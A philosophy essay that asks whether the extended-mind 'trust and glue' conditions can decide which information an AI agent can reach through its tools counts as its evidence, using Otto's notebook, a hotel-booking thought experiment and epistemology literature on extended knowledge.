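# The extended-mind conditions as a test of what counts as an AI agent's evidence

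## Otto's notebook and the question it raises for AI agents

In the philosophy of mind, the extended mind thesis holds that part of a person's mind can lie outside the body, in objects on which the person constantly relies. Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the thesis its classic statement in *The Extended Mind* (1998), where they argued that an entry in a notebook can be part of what its owner believes, even while the notebook is shut. They also identified four features of the owner's relation to the notebook that make this plausible. Other philosophers have since treated those features as conditions for deciding which objects qualify as part of a person's mind.

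The conditions may have a new use in deciding what counts as an AI agent's evidence, meaning the information that fixes what it is rational for the agent to believe. An AI agent is a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, connected to software that lets it search the web, read files, query a database or run code. It can reach far more information than it is working with at any moment, and anyone judging what it did needs to know which of that information belongs to its evidence. If a shut notebook can hold some of a person's beliefs, perhaps an unopened database can hold some of an agent's evidence, provided the agent relies on the database as the person relies on the notebook.

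### Otto and Inga

Inga hears from a friend about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York and decides to go. She thinks for a moment, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease. He carries a notebook everywhere, writes down what he learns, and looks it up when he needs it. He hears about the same exhibition, finds the museum's address in his notebook, and walks there too.

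The argument begins with Inga. It seems clear that she believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she stopped to think about it. She was not thinking of the address at the time, but people hold most of their beliefs without thinking of them. These are standing beliefs, and a belief about a friend's address is a typical example.

Clark and Chalmers argue that a piece of information in Inga's head is a standing belief because of the role it plays. It is there when she needs it, and together with her wish to see the exhibition, it explains why she walks to 53rd Street. The entry in Otto's notebook is also there when he needs it, and together with the same wish, it explains the same walk. They conclude that Otto, too, believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked. Rejecting the entry because it is outside his head would assume the point in dispute.

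The argument depends mostly on the claim that a state counts as a belief because of the role it plays. In *Memento's Revenge*, a reply to critics written for a 2010 collection, Clark calls this functionalism, the view that what matters is what a state does within the whole system, whatever it is made of. Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, two of the critics he answers, deny that marks on paper could play this role, because ink has meaning only by convention while brain states have meaning of their own. Clark replies by imagining Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words and read them back later. Hardly anyone would deny that those pictures are part of the Martians' memory, even though the words in them get their meaning by convention.

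Clark and Chalmers also admit that their use of "belief" may depart from ordinary usage. They argue that the word *ought* to cover Otto's case, because a notion that covers both him and Inga explains more.

Many people respond that Otto at first believed only that the address was in the notebook, and formed a belief about the street after he looked. Clark calls this the "Otto 2-step" and reports that it is still the most common reaction. He answers that the same story would fit Inga. She believed that her memory held the address, consulted it, and then formed a belief about the street. Nobody describes her that way, because she uses her memory without holding any view about it. Otto has used the notebook for so long that he uses it just as unthinkingly, and adding a belief about the notebook would needlessly complicate the explanation of everything he does. This answer is weaker when the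 habit is less ingrained, and the two-step story might well be right for someone who bought the notebook last week.

Clark and Chalmers also imagine Twin Otto, who is just like Otto except that some time ago he mistakenly wrote down 51st Street as the museum's address. The two men are now physical duplicates from the skin inwards, yet Twin Otto walks to 51st Street. Clark and Chalmers conclude that he believes the museum is there, and that the difference between his belief and Otto's lies entirely in the notebooks. Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge had already argued that the content of a thought can depend on the thinker's surroundings, for instance on which liquid fills the lakes where the thinker grew up. However, the twins in their examples behave identically, whereas Otto and Twin Otto walk to different streets.

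The case relies on a more general rule, which Clark later named the parity principle. According to this principle, if part of the world works in a way that people would unhesitatingly call thinking had it happened inside a head, it is part of the thinker's cognitive process. Clark and Chalmers introduced the idea with players of the computer game Tetris, who rotate falling shapes on the screen instead of in their heads. Clark describes the principle as a rule of thumb. It removes location as a reason for excluding something, but leaves open how closely a person must be connected to an external store of information before its contents count as beliefs.

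### The four conditions

Clark and Chalmers approach that question through the differences a critic might raise between Otto and Inga. Otto's notebook could be stolen, and he can't read it in the shower or in the dark. Inga's memory is also vulnerable, since a surgeon could tamper with her brain, and she still has her beliefs when she is asleep or too drunk to recall them. For both, the important thing is that the information is easy to get at in most situations where it would be useful.

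Clark and Chalmers use the case of Lucy, a friend of Inga's, to answer the objection that the link between Otto and his notebook is slow and narrow. Lucy's memory is poorly connected to the rest of her mind, so she recalls the address less efficiently, but in their view she still believes it. They would be more reluctant to say she believes it if she had to struggle to recall it, with mixed results, or needed a psychotherapist to bring it out. They would also be reluctant to say Otto believes something because it is in a book he consulted just once.

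From the central case they then draw four features:

1. Constancy. The notebook is a constant in Otto's life: where its information would be relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it.
2. Easy availability. The information in the notebook is "directly available without difficulty".
3. Automatic endorsement. When Otto retrieves information from the notebook, he automatically endorses it.
4. Past endorsement. Otto consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook as a consequence of that endorsement.

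Later writers often call these the "trust and glue" conditions. Clark and Chalmers write that the word "belief" applies less clearly as a case loses these features, and that cases in the middle may have no definite answer. They did not present the conditions as a definition. A person who often acts without checking their personal organiser, or who says "I don't know" when the answer is in it, has a weaker claim to believe what is written there. Clark and Chalmers expected the Internet to fail several of the conditions for most users.

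Clark and Chalmers had particular doubts about the fourth feature, past endorsement. They call its status as a criterion "arguable" because a person can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering, without first endorsing them. The other three features, they say, "certainly play a crucial role". Past endorsement also differs from the others in concerning history. Even constancy, they point out, can be read as a disposition, a matter of what Otto would do now, and they want what he believes to depend mainly on present facts.

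The doubt about the fourth condition matters a great deal when the information is stored somewhere other than a private notebook. If the condition is required, a database that other people filled will almost never hold anyone's beliefs, because the user never endorsed its entries. If it isn't required, a person can believe things they have never thought about, as long as the information is easy to find and they would trust it on sight.

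In *Memento's Revenge* Clark gives a shorter list, which he presents as the original paper's, although it differs. The resource must be "reliably available and typically invoked", so that Otto checks it before saying he doesn't know something. He must "more-or-less automatically" endorse what he retrieves. And the information must be easy to access when he needs it.

Clark's list no longer includes past endorsement, and it treats trust as a matter of degree. Otto should find an entry about as trustworthy as something he clearly remembers, and he should not usually examine it critically, the way people examine the opinions of others. Clark uses this list to admit the notebook and a brain implant. He excludes a book in his home library, and also Google on a phone, which fails the condition on trust.

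Clark allows that the notebook would stop being part of Otto's cognitive economy once Otto noticed somebody tampering with it and started to double-check what he read. He accepts that Otto might also become suspicious without good reason. Trust in this sense describes how Otto treats the notebook, which may not match how accurate it is.

### How an agent stores and reaches information

In their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Max van Duijn, Michiel van der Meer and colleagues describe an agent as a language model plus a harness, which is ordinary code wrapped around the model. The harness assembles the text that the model receives, runs the tools, tracks the state of the task, and calls the model repeatedly until the task is done.

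Such a system can store information in several places. The weights are the numbers inside the model that hold what it learned in training, and only further training changes them. The context window is the text the model can use at one step. Van Duijn and colleagues compare the context window to working memory and the weights to long-term knowledge. They describe external storage, which the harness adds, as "much like a notebook" that holds logs of past interactions, facts and data for later retrieval.

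An agent uses a tool call to bring material from the external store into the context window. The model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a search for certain words. The harness recognises the request, runs the search, and adds the result to the context window. Then the model runs again on the longer text. The store's contents have no effect on what the model writes until they are added in this way. Designers have been moving more and more into such stores. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of the field, describes the steady shift of work from the model's weights to outside memory, skills and protocols as what recent designs have in common.

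In *ChatGPT, extended*, Paul Smart, Robert Clowes and Andy Clark (2025) describe Digital Andy, a system they built to answer questions about Clark's philosophy using an older OpenAI model. Its external store holds 58 of Clark's publications, nearly 980,000 words, which they split in one version into 7,931 paragraphs. When a user types a question, an app converts it into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the 20 paragraphs whose numbers are closest, and pastes them into the context window beside the question. The model therefore has about a quarter of one per cent of the store's paragraphs in its context window when it answers.

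Smart and colleagues ask whether Digital Andy is a case like Otto's. Each has a network that holds some information (a brain or a set of weights) and draws on a store outside it. But Otto opens his notebook himself, whereas in Digital Andy the app searches the store before the model receives anything, then gives the model the result. Mainly for this reason, they conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system, though the three of them do not all give this point the same importance. They add that newer agentic models avoid this problem because they can start a search themselves.

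Letting a model start its own searches brings back a difficulty from Otto's case. The model has to name the tool and compose the query, and it may first write out why the answer is likely to be in that database. The two-step explanation, in which the agent first believes that the answer is in the store and then looks it up, seemed unnecessary for Otto but fits this behaviour rather well. A designer could have the harness run the look-up automatically at every step, which would make the store as unobtrusive as Otto's notebook, but the model would then be a passive recipient again. I think most defenders of the extended-mind view would respond that we should stop identifying the agent with the model.

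If the agent is the model and the harness together, as in the textbook's definition, then the agent starts any look-up that the harness starts.

Whether an agent meets the conditions also depends on the design of its harness. *Memory in the Loop* (2026), a study of fast memory for language agents, divides the conditions into two groups. Whether the information is always available and quick to reach depends on the store. Whether the agent rarely acts without consulting the store, and whether it accepts what it finds, depends on how the harness connects the store to the model. The harness can require the consultation or leave the model to decide whether to call a tool. The same database can therefore meet the conditions in one agent but not in another.

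For questions about evidence, the important distinction is between what is in the agent's context window and what it could still fetch. Once an agent has opened a customer's file, the text is in its context window, and the agent is like Otto after he has read the address in his notebook. He has the address by then, whether or not the extended-mind theory is true. The conditions matter for reachable information, which the agent has not yet retrieved but could get with its tools, like the address in the notebook while it is still in Otto's pocket.

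### A closed hotel

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a room at a particular hotel for Friday. The agent's context window contains the request and a booking page that still offers rooms. The agent has a web search tool but books and pays for the room without using it. The hotel had closed permanently two weeks earlier, and a single search for its name would have brought up the announcement.

Derek Parfit distinguished several senses of "wrong" that help in judging whether an agent did what it ought to have done. *Not knowing everything that matters*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, sets them out. An act is wrong in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong supposing the agent's beliefs about those facts were true. It is wrong in the evidence-relative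 sense if it would be wrong supposing the agent believed what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe, and those beliefs were true. An evidence-relative obligation is what an agent ought to do given its evidence.

The agent should not have booked the hotel given all the facts, but the booking was fine given what it believed, if it believed anything. Whether it should have booked given its evidence depends on what counts as its evidence, since the agent and the hotel are the same either way. If its evidence is what its weights and context window contain, everything indicated that the hotel was open, and the user was unlucky. If its evidence includes what one search would have returned, the agent had decisive reason to believe that the hotel was closed, and it spent the user's money anyway.

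Parfit's phrase "the available evidence" does not settle the matter, and The Philosophers' Magazine lists the evidence available and the evidence available *to her* as separate things to ask about. Benjamin Kiesewetter's *What kind of perspectivism?* (2018) shows that the problem is general. Perspectivists hold that a person's obligations depend on what the person believes, knows or is in a position to know. In an example Kiesewetter takes from Judith Jarvis Thomson, Billy comes home and flips his light switch, as he does every evening, and through an unpredictable chain of coincidences the current burns his neighbour Alice. Perspectivists say that Billy did nothing impermissible. But they still have to say which body of evidence counts, and Kiesewetter faults a leading perspectivist, Michael Zimmerman, for choosing the wrong one. Billy's defence is that he could not have found out about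 the danger, and the booking agent lacks that defence because it could have found out about the hotel with one tool call.

Perhaps, instead, the announcement was not part of the agent's evidence, and its mistake was failing to search before paying. *Epistemic Norms on Evidence-Gathering* describes, and then challenges, an orthodox view on which the norms for belief concern only the evidence a person already has, not when to gather more. Someone who holds that view can still blame the agent, but has to base the duty to search on something else, such as what the agent owes the user whose money it spends. The two complaints lead to different verdicts when searching is slow or expensive, because a duty to search can then lapse, but evidence the agent already has is still evidence.

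### From belief to evidence

Clark and Chalmers offered the four conditions as conditions on belief, not evidence. The philosopher Åsa Wikforss, who thinks they are too weak even for belief, likewise separates what a person believes from what the person knows. Using the conditions to test evidence would mean that information an agent can reach is part of its evidence if and only if the agent's relation to the store meets them, and that claim needs a separate argument.

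Twin Otto trusts his notebook as Otto does, but he has written down the wrong location for the museum, so he falsely believes that it is on 51st Street. If only known facts count as evidence, the location he wrote down is not part of his evidence, however well his notebook meets the extended-mind conditions.

Clark and Chalmers were also writing about human believers, and whether a language model believes anything is in dispute. Smart and colleagues call it "far from clear" that talk of belief and knowledge is warranted for Digital Andy, and they suggest that readers who dislike such talk think of extended computation instead. Clark's account could apply to machines, because he refuses to tie cognition to the way normal human brains work. He asks only that people or other thinkers typically trust the stored information and that it guide their choices, reasoning and behaviour in roughly the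 usual ways. An agent's database could meet that standard and so do for the agent what a belief does for a person. Whether that is enough to make its contents evidence depends on what it takes to have evidence.

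## Whether an extended belief is also evidence

Even if Clark and Chalmers are right that Otto believes the museum is on 53rd Street while his notebook is shut, the address may not be part of his evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes evidence as the kind of thing that can make a difference to what a person is justified in believing. Some beliefs make no such difference. A gambler may be convinced that his number will come up. His conviction functions as a belief because it explains why he places the bet, but it gives him no reason to expect a win.

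Anyone who argues from the four conditions to evidence therefore needs an extra premise. Otto's relation to his notebook meets the conditions, so by the extended mind thesis he believes what he wrote there. To conclude that the entry is also part of his evidence, we have to assume that whatever a person believes is part of that person's evidence, and the gambler's case shows that this assumption is false.

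The conditions cannot show that an extended belief is also evidence, because none of them concerns a person's grounds. Otto could dream of an address, accept it on waking and write it down. The entry would then meet all four conditions, even past endorsement, which requires only that he accepted the information, not that he had a good reason to.

In *The Narrow Mind*, Brie Gertler imagines an evil demon who controls the thoughts of a woman called Elsa and gives her whatever beliefs he likes. The demon is always there, Elsa receives the beliefs without effort, and she cannot help accepting them. To meet the condition of past endorsement, Gertler adds that Elsa once mistook the demon for a virtuous being and gave him permission to choose her beliefs. Blanket permission is perhaps a poor substitute for endorsing each belief, but Clark and Chalmers doubted that this condition was necessary.

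Gertler argues that if meeting the four conditions were enough to make something part of a mind, the demon would be part of Elsa's. Yet when Elsa wonders whether a demon controls her, she is surely wondering about something outside herself. Gertler expects Clark and Chalmers to accept that the demon is part of Elsa's mind. A similar result about evidence would be much harder to accept, because it would make it rational for Elsa to believe whatever the demon's whims supported.

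A better premise would cover only justified beliefs. In *Access Internalism and the Extended Mind*, Declan Smithies holds that any justified belief can justify others. Inga's belief that the museum is on 53rd Street, for instance, supports the belief that it is north of 42nd Street. If justified standing beliefs are evidence, and Otto's entry is a justified standing belief, then the entry is evidence. But Otto's belief would then have to be justified as well as meet the four conditions. Philosophers also disagree about whether even an ordinary memory counts as evidence while the person is thinking of something else.

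### What it takes to have evidence

Feldman and Conee (1985), in *Evidentialism*, argued that the quality of a believer's evidence determines whether a belief is justified. Their view needs an account of which evidence a believer has, and Richard Feldman offered one in *Having Evidence* (1988). According to Perrine (2018), in *Evidentialism, Knowledge, and Evidence Possession*, Feldman counts information stored in a person's mind as that person's evidence only if it is "available and acceptable". Feldman says little about what makes information acceptable, but he argues that it is available only if the person is currently thinking of it.

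On this account, Otto's unread entry is not part of his evidence, because he is not thinking about 53rd Street. For the same reason, Inga's memory of the address is not part of her evidence until she recalls it.

Feldman later explicitly compared memories to books in an example that Smithies recounts. Jones assures his friend that she can complete the hike to Precarious Peak, and she believes him. In one version, she has a stored memory that Jones tends to overestimate her abilities, but it hasn't crossed her mind. In the other, an unopened guidebook in her pocket lists the hike as suitable only for expert climbers. Feldman says that in both versions her belief is rational given the state she is in, but her methods are poor, because she should have searched her memory or opened the guidebook. Like Clark and Chalmers, he treats a memory and a book in the pocket alike, but he draws the opposite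 conclusion, that neither supplies any evidence until the person consults it.

Gertler argues similarly about the mind. She agrees that Otto's notebook and his standing beliefs have the same status, but concludes that strictly speaking neither is part of his mind. On her view, the mind, in the sense that matters for the self, consists only of what a person is currently thinking and feeling. Otto's notebook affects where he walks only by changing what he consciously believes when he reads it. Twin Otto's notebook has "51st" where Otto's has "53rd", but if Twin Otto misread his entry as "53rd", he would walk to the same street as Otto.

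Feldman's account conflicts with Perrine's observation that he knows where he lives and that he has a sibling even in dreamless sleep. Evidentialists generally hold that knowledge requires justification, and nothing in a sleeper's current thoughts justifies these beliefs, so on Feldman's account Perrine would lose most of his knowledge every night.

Feldman answers that the sleeper knows these things "dispositionally", meaning that he would know them if he thought of them. Smithies objects that people do not already know everything they would know if they thought of it. Anyone who considered whether they were thinking about rhubarb would know that they were, but someone with no thought of rhubarb does not know this, since it isn't true. He also discusses Feldman's example of an expert and a novice who see the same scarlet tanager. The bird looks the same to both, but only the expert knows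 what it is. The obvious explanation is that she knows what scarlet tanagers look like, and she has that knowledge without reciting it to herself.

So an account of evidence should probably include some stored information, but it is hard to say how much. Kevin McCain, whose view Perrine also examines, includes whatever a person would bring to mind when reflecting on the question at hand. This excludes a woman called Sara's memory of a rainy day when she was three, because she could recover it only through years of therapy. Clark and Chalmers drew a similar line in Lucy's case.

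It is unclear whether Otto's entry passes McCain's test. If someone asks Otto where the museum is, he reaches for the notebook and has the street in mind a few seconds later. The entry is evidence if taking out the notebook is part of how Otto reflects, but not if reflecting covers only what he could do without looking at anything. McCain also follows Feldman in drawing a person's evidence from the information stored in the person's mind. The four conditions are meant to settle whether that information includes the notebook's contents, so on McCain's view they would have some bearing on what Otto's evidence is.

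One of Perrine's counterexamples to McCain suggests that a person's habits matter less for evidence than for belief. It concerns Ray, a prejudiced scholar whose own studies happen to support one of his prejudices. When Ray thinks about the subject, only his prejudiced reasons come to mind, though he could summarise the studies if asked. Perrine argues that Ray's memories of the studies are still part of his evidence. If that is right, a source's contents can be evidence for someone without the habit of consulting it that the constancy condition requires. Otherwise people could get rid of unwelcome evidence by habitually ignoring it.

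Timothy Williamson has a different account, which *The 'Extendedness' of Scientific Evidence* (Kerr and Gelfert, 2014) summarises as the view that a person's evidence is everything that person knows. This deals with both the gambler and Elsa, since the gambler doesn't know that he will win and the demon's whims don't give Elsa knowledge.

On Williamson's view, the museum's address is part of Otto's evidence if he knows, before he looks in his notebook, that the museum is on 53rd Street. According to the extended mind thesis, he believes this, and the notebook entry is correct, so the remaining question is whether his belief meets the other requirements for knowledge. A 2018 review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews reports that Zoe Drayson sees a close parallel between the two theories. She argues that Williamson, like Clark and Chalmers, defends his view by appeal to more general explanations,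 so if the argument works for one side, it works for the other. The parallel makes it natural to hold both views, but it does not show that Otto knows the address.

### Smithies's argument against the extended mind

Smithies defines access internalism as the view that a person has justification to believe something if and only if reflection alone gives them justification to believe that they have it. Reflection here means introspection together with reasoning that does not depend on experience. Inga can recall the address from memory, but Otto has to read it in his notebook, which takes perception. On this view, the unread entry therefore cannot justify any of his beliefs and is not part of his evidence.

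Smithies supports the view by considering thoughts that seem absurd. Suppose a woman could have justification to believe it is raining without having justification to believe that she had any. She would then be justified in doubting whether she had justification, or at least in leaving the question open. So she would be justified in thinking "It is raining, but it is an open question whether I have any justification for believing so." Smithies thinks nobody could be justified in believing that. A similar argument is meant to show that anyone who has justification to believe that they have justification does in fact have it. He concludes that people always have special access to the facts about what they have justification to believe. He argues that the best explanation is that these facts depend only on things people can discover by reflection.

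Smithies then uses this special access to argue against the extended mind. If people have this access, anything that justifies a belief is open to introspection. Any justified belief can justify other beliefs, but beliefs in a notebook, if there were any, would not all be open to introspection. Smithies infers that the special access and the extended mind cannot both be real, and he rejects the extended mind.

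The claim that all beliefs can justify others is very close to the premise missing from the argument about Otto's evidence. A defender of extended evidence would use the claim to infer that the entry is evidence because it is a belief, while Smithies uses it to infer that the entry is not a belief because it cannot do what evidence does. Someone who rejects the claim can avoid Smithies's conclusion about belief. But under access internalism, the unread entry would still not be evidence, so Otto would have a belief about the street that gave him no support for anything else.

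Clark and Chalmers suggest another solution, which is to treat reading the notebook as Otto's form of introspection. Gertler gives a reason to doubt this. Suppose Otto shares his notebook with a twin, Ingo, who also has Alzheimer's disease, and each trusts the other's entries as much as his own. Ingo can then find out what Otto believes the same way Otto does, by looking it up.

Otto, like Ingo, depends on the assumption that this is the notebook Otto relies on, so Ingo's need for that information doesn't give Otto an advantage. Suppose that someone secretly replaces the notebook for an hour with a copy that differs only in giving 51st Street as the museum's address. If Otto consults the copy to find out what he believes, he will be wrong about his own belief. Smithies likewise insists on a difference between perceiving and introspecting.

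John Gibbons (2006), in *Access Externalism*, rejects the introspection requirement altogether. In his main example, a man seems to remember seeing eggs in the fridge last night and expects to have eggs for breakfast. His belief is justified in the first version of the example, but in the second he has missed a note on the fridge door saying the eggs have run out. His memories and experiences are the same in both versions, but Gibbons argues that in the second he should have known there were no eggs, so he is not justified in expecting them. For Gibbons, what people have justification to believe depends on what they are in a position to know, which can include what they would learn by looking.

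This example resembles the case of the closed hotel. Smithies answers that Gibbons confuses two senses of "should". The man should believe that he will have eggs given the evidence he has, but he shouldn't given the evidence he could easily have obtained. On this view, the note makes him careless but doesn't make his belief unjustified. Smithies adds that Gibbons cannot explain people's special access to facts about their own justification without assuming that they have it.

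Smithies's argument against extended belief depends heavily on his case for access internalism, as the review in NDPR notes. Other kinds of internalism fit the extended mind well. Smithies accepts that it doesn't conflict with mentalism, the view that justification depends only on a person's mental states, since some of those states might lie partly outside the head. Milena Bartholain's thesis on combining internalism about justification with externalism about mental states, *Externalist Internalism* (2023), defends a more permissive access internalism based on what she calls "ready access". If a notebook in Otto's pocket counts as readily accessible, an internalist could accept its entry as evidence.

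### Knowledge of things nobody has read

The most common objection to extended knowledge is that there would be far too much of it. Williamson holds that everything a person knows is part of their evidence, so on his view there would also be too much evidence. Carter and Kallestrup (2018), in *Extended circularity*, use the example of Telo, who has a normal memory and keeps a phone book in a drawer by his telephone. If the phone book were part of his memory, he would apparently know every number in it. But he consults it only occasionally and leaves it in the drawer, so it may not meet the extended-mind conditions. A phone book that he carried everywhere and used constantly would be harder to exclude.

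In *Extended knowledge overextended?*, Nikolaj Pedersen and Jens Christian Bjerring turn the worry into an argument. They start from reliabilism, the view that a true belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process forms or sustains it. A well-kept notebook or file reliably sustains beliefs. So if a reliable store meets the four conditions, its owner knows every true entry in it.

They illustrate the result with a woman called Lone, who spends a month copying facts from reliable websites into a searchable document on her phone. It lists every Super Bowl winner, the birthdays of past Academy Award winners, the first 10,000 entries in the 17 times table, and 20 years of daily exchange rates between the US dollar and the Korean won. Lone consciously accepts each fact as she pastes it in, then uses the document often and trusts what she finds. She meets all four conditions, so she knows that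 17 times 8,417 is 143,089, whether or not she could work it out. Pedersen and Bjerring call this "restricted omniscience", complete or nearly complete knowledge of some limited subject.

Lone had to spend a month on it, but if past endorsement is not required, people can acquire such knowledge with no effort. Many phone owners regularly consult Reuters or the Encyclopaedia Britannica, can open them in seconds and accept what they read there. By the same argument, they already know every true statement on those sites. In a 2015 paper, David Ludwig called this an "explosion of knowledge". He argued that on the extended-mind view, people who rely on Wikipedia and Google have millions of standing beliefs about things they have never considered, such as the birth dates of Moroccan politicians.

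Many philosophers find this absurd because it seems to turn people who have learned nothing into experts. In *Extended Belief and Extended Knowledge*, Wikforss (2014) asks whether a person with the right files on her phone believes that Iceland's marine exports in 2011 were worth 252 billion krónur. Katalin Farkas imagines Lotte, who carries a searchable history of Europe in 37 volumes and trusts it completely, and doubts that this makes Lotte an expert on English history.

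One answer to the complaint about expertise is that an expert can explain events, connect them and notice mistakes, and Lotte may know a great many facts without being able to do any of this. Pedersen and Bjerring note that the complaint depends on treating expertise as a matter of how much someone knows. They leave open whether the spread of knowledge refutes the extended mind thesis or is just a surprising consequence of it.

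Extended evidence is harder to accept. Wikforss supposes that Lotte mistakenly thinks the Battle of Hastings took place in 1096, while her 37-volume history gives the right date, 1066. If everything in those volumes is part of Lotte's evidence, she has had overwhelming evidence against 1096 all along, and her belief is irrational. Most people would say only that she doesn't know the date, or perhaps that she should have looked it up.

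The NDPR review describes Kenneth Aizawa's objection, which uses an example of two students taking an exam. Opie attends the classes, studies hard and gets 92. Otis does none of the work, copies the material onto cards, secretly reads them during the exam, and also gets 92. When the professor questions him, Otis argues that his cards meet the trust-and-glue conditions and are no different from the calculators that everyone could use, but she fails him.

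Aizawa thinks this counts against extended knowledge, but the reviewer suggests that credit in education may follow special rules. An exam of this kind measures what students can do without cards, so Otis deserves to fail even if he had excellent evidence for every answer. He had also read the cards by the time he answered, so his cheating doesn't show whether they were part of his evidence while they were still in his pocket.

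### Preventing the spread at belief

Wikforss thinks the mistake comes earlier, in attributing the beliefs to Otto and Lotte at all. She agrees with Clark and Chalmers that a state is a belief because of its role in explaining what people think and do, but argues that the notebook entry does not play that role. Inga's belief about 53rd Street combines directly with her wish to see the exhibition. Otto has to notice that he doesn't remember the address, want to find it, believe that the notebook contains it, open the notebook, and trust what he reads.

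Clark answers this kind of objection by saying that a similar two-step story would fit Inga. Wikforss replies that it would not. If Inga had believed only that her memory contained the address, she would not have had a standing belief about the street, and everyone in the debate agrees that she had one.

Wikforss also considers what happens when the facts change. The museum once moved temporarily to Queens. On hearing this, Inga would stop believing that it was on 53rd Street or in Manhattan. Otto might understand the news just as well, but his old entry would stay the same until he corrected it. Until then, according to the extended mind thesis, he would believe both that the museum was on 53rd Street and that it wasn't. People do sometimes hold contradictory beliefs, but usually for some psychological reason, such as distraction or self-deception. Otto's beliefs contradict each other only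 because the thesis counts his old entry as one of them.

In her view, outside information is part of a person's beliefs only if it responds to evidence and interacts directly with the person's other beliefs and desires. Notebooks and phones fail this requirement, though they can meet all four of Clark and Chalmers's conditions. An agent's database would often fail it too, unless its designers made it update every affected entry when new facts were added.

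The requirement also brings belief closer to evidence, because information that responds to evidence in this way is a good candidate for knowledge. Some difference remains, since Wikforss allows that an irrational belief can still respond to evidence to some extent.

Pedersen and Bjerring object that this solution depends on current technology. They imagine a brain implant that lets people retrieve facts from the Internet as easily as they recall their own memories. Its contents could interact with their beliefs as directly as biological memory does, and they would then know an enormous amount they had never read. Wikforss accepts that such a device is possible, so her proposal excludes today's phones without permanently limiting extended knowledge. It might not need a permanent limit, because someone who could recall the date of any battle, and whose other beliefs changed to fit it, would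 be much less like Lotte with her unread volumes.

### A reason to trust the notebook

Carter and Kallestrup propose another way to limit extended knowledge. They start with Keith Lehrer's example of TrueTemp, a man who has a thermometer implanted in his head without knowing it. The device regularly gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, and he accepts them without question. He seems to meet Clark's three conditions, but many philosophers deny that he knows the temperature. Carter and Kallestrup suggest that this is because he has never recognised the device as reliable, so his accuracy isn't due to any ability of his own.

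They therefore add the condition that the user must endorse the reliability of the resource. This is different from past endorsement, which concerns each piece of information. Otto might have accepted every entry in his notebook without ever asking whether the notebook was a good way to preserve them.

An endorsement made for a bad reason does not help. If TrueTemp believed his thermometer was reliable because he read it in a fortune cookie, he would be no closer to knowing the temperature. Carter and Kallestrup therefore require the endorsement to be reliable, which is a problem for Otto because his biological memory is failing. An endorsement that depended on it would be unreliable, and he would soon forget it.

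Otto could write in the notebook that the notebook is reliable, but he would then be relying on the notebook to establish its own reliability. A guidebook to Rome likewise does not become more trustworthy by including the claim that everything in it is reliable. Carter and Kallestrup conclude that the endorsement must also be non-circular, and Otto seems unable to give a non-circular one.

To test the notebook by comparing what he wrote on several occasions with what he later read, Otto would have to remember what he had written. Carter and Kallestrup grant that a trusted friend with a good memory could give him a reliable and non-circular endorsement of the notebook, but he would have to record the endorsement in the notebook to keep it, and relying on it would then be circular.

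They add that an endorsement must be rational from the person's own point of view. TrueTemp might hear about his implant from a reliable informant and still have good reason to doubt the report, since he knows of nobody else with such an ability.

Some philosophers think this kind of circularity is often harmless. Michael Bergmann holds that relying on a source to support itself is a problem only when someone already doubts the source. Carter and Kallestrup reply that the argument would not help Otto even if he had no opinion about the notebook, because he could not rationally accept its record of past successes unless he already accepted that it was reliable.

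A more serious difficulty is that Inga has never endorsed the reliability of her memory, and she could hardly check it without using it. The added condition seems to hold Otto to a higher standard than Inga, which is what the parity principle was meant to prevent. Carter and Kallestrup suggest that the conditions might apply only to resources outside the body. They also suggest waiving the added condition when an outside resource replaces an innate capacity that people normally have. But the notebook replaces Otto's memory, so that waiver would seem to exempt him too, and the puzzle would disappear.

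The NDPR reviewer adds that circularity is a problem for most theories of knowledge, so it may be no greater a problem for extended knowledge. Carter and Kallestrup present the circle as a puzzle and do not claim to have refuted extended cognition.

The condition is much easier to meet for people with good memories. Lone, for example, chose the websites herself and remembers why she considers them reliable. The condition also adds a requirement that was missing from the argument about evidence, which is that the user must have a good reason to trust the source. This would exclude the beliefs Elsa's demon gives her, because she has no such reason to trust him. Excluding Otto's dreamt address would require a further restriction, because a notebook can reliably preserve something he had no reason to write down.

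### Evidence without an extended mind

Kerr and Gelfert begin with the evidence that scientists gather using instruments, rather than the evidence that a particular person has. They argue that evidence can extend beyond the head even if minds and knowledge do not. In their main example, engineers lower tools thousands of feet into an oil well to measure temperature, pressure and other properties of the fluids inside. Software filters and processes the measurements, and analysts see the results as graphs. Before this technology, geologists examined pieces of rock that came up during drilling. Kerr and Gelfert argue that if the geologists' observations were evidence about the rock and its fluids, the output of the new system is too.

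They generalise this into an "Evidential Parity Principle", modelled on Clark and Chalmers's principle about thinking. If people would readily call a process evidence-gathering when one person did it in their head, it is also evidence-gathering when a group or a machine does it. They add that some evidence could never come from one person working alone, such as the results of a double-blind drug trial, where each person involved must lack part of the information.

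This seems right about scientific practice, and it shows that the four conditions are not necessary for something to *be* evidence. The measurements from the well are evidence before anyone has looked at them, and no one needs to accept them automatically or to have endorsed them in the past. But Kerr and Gelfert distinguish there being evidence for a claim from someone's having that evidence. The online announcement that the hotel had closed was evidence as soon as it appeared. The Evidential Parity Principle does not settle the question about the booking agent, which was whether it *had* that evidence when it paid for the room.

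Kerr and Gelfert also describe a case in which someone seems to have evidence without knowledge. Barton monitors the pressure in an oil well with a broken gauge, which happens to give accurate readings because of freak weather. When it shows that the pressure is dangerously high, Barton does not know that the pressure is that high, because he is right only by luck. Kerr and Gelfert find it more natural to say that he still has evidence of it. Williamson could reply that Barton does know what the gauge shows, and that this reading is his evidence. If so, a person can have good evidence about the pressure without the pressure itself being part of that evidence.

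### Necessary, sufficient, both or neither

The four conditions are not sufficient for having evidence, because Otto's dreamt address meets them but is not part of his evidence. At most, they could be sufficient together with something else. Williamson's view would add truth and whatever else knowledge requires, while Carter and Kallestrup would add a good reason to trust the source.

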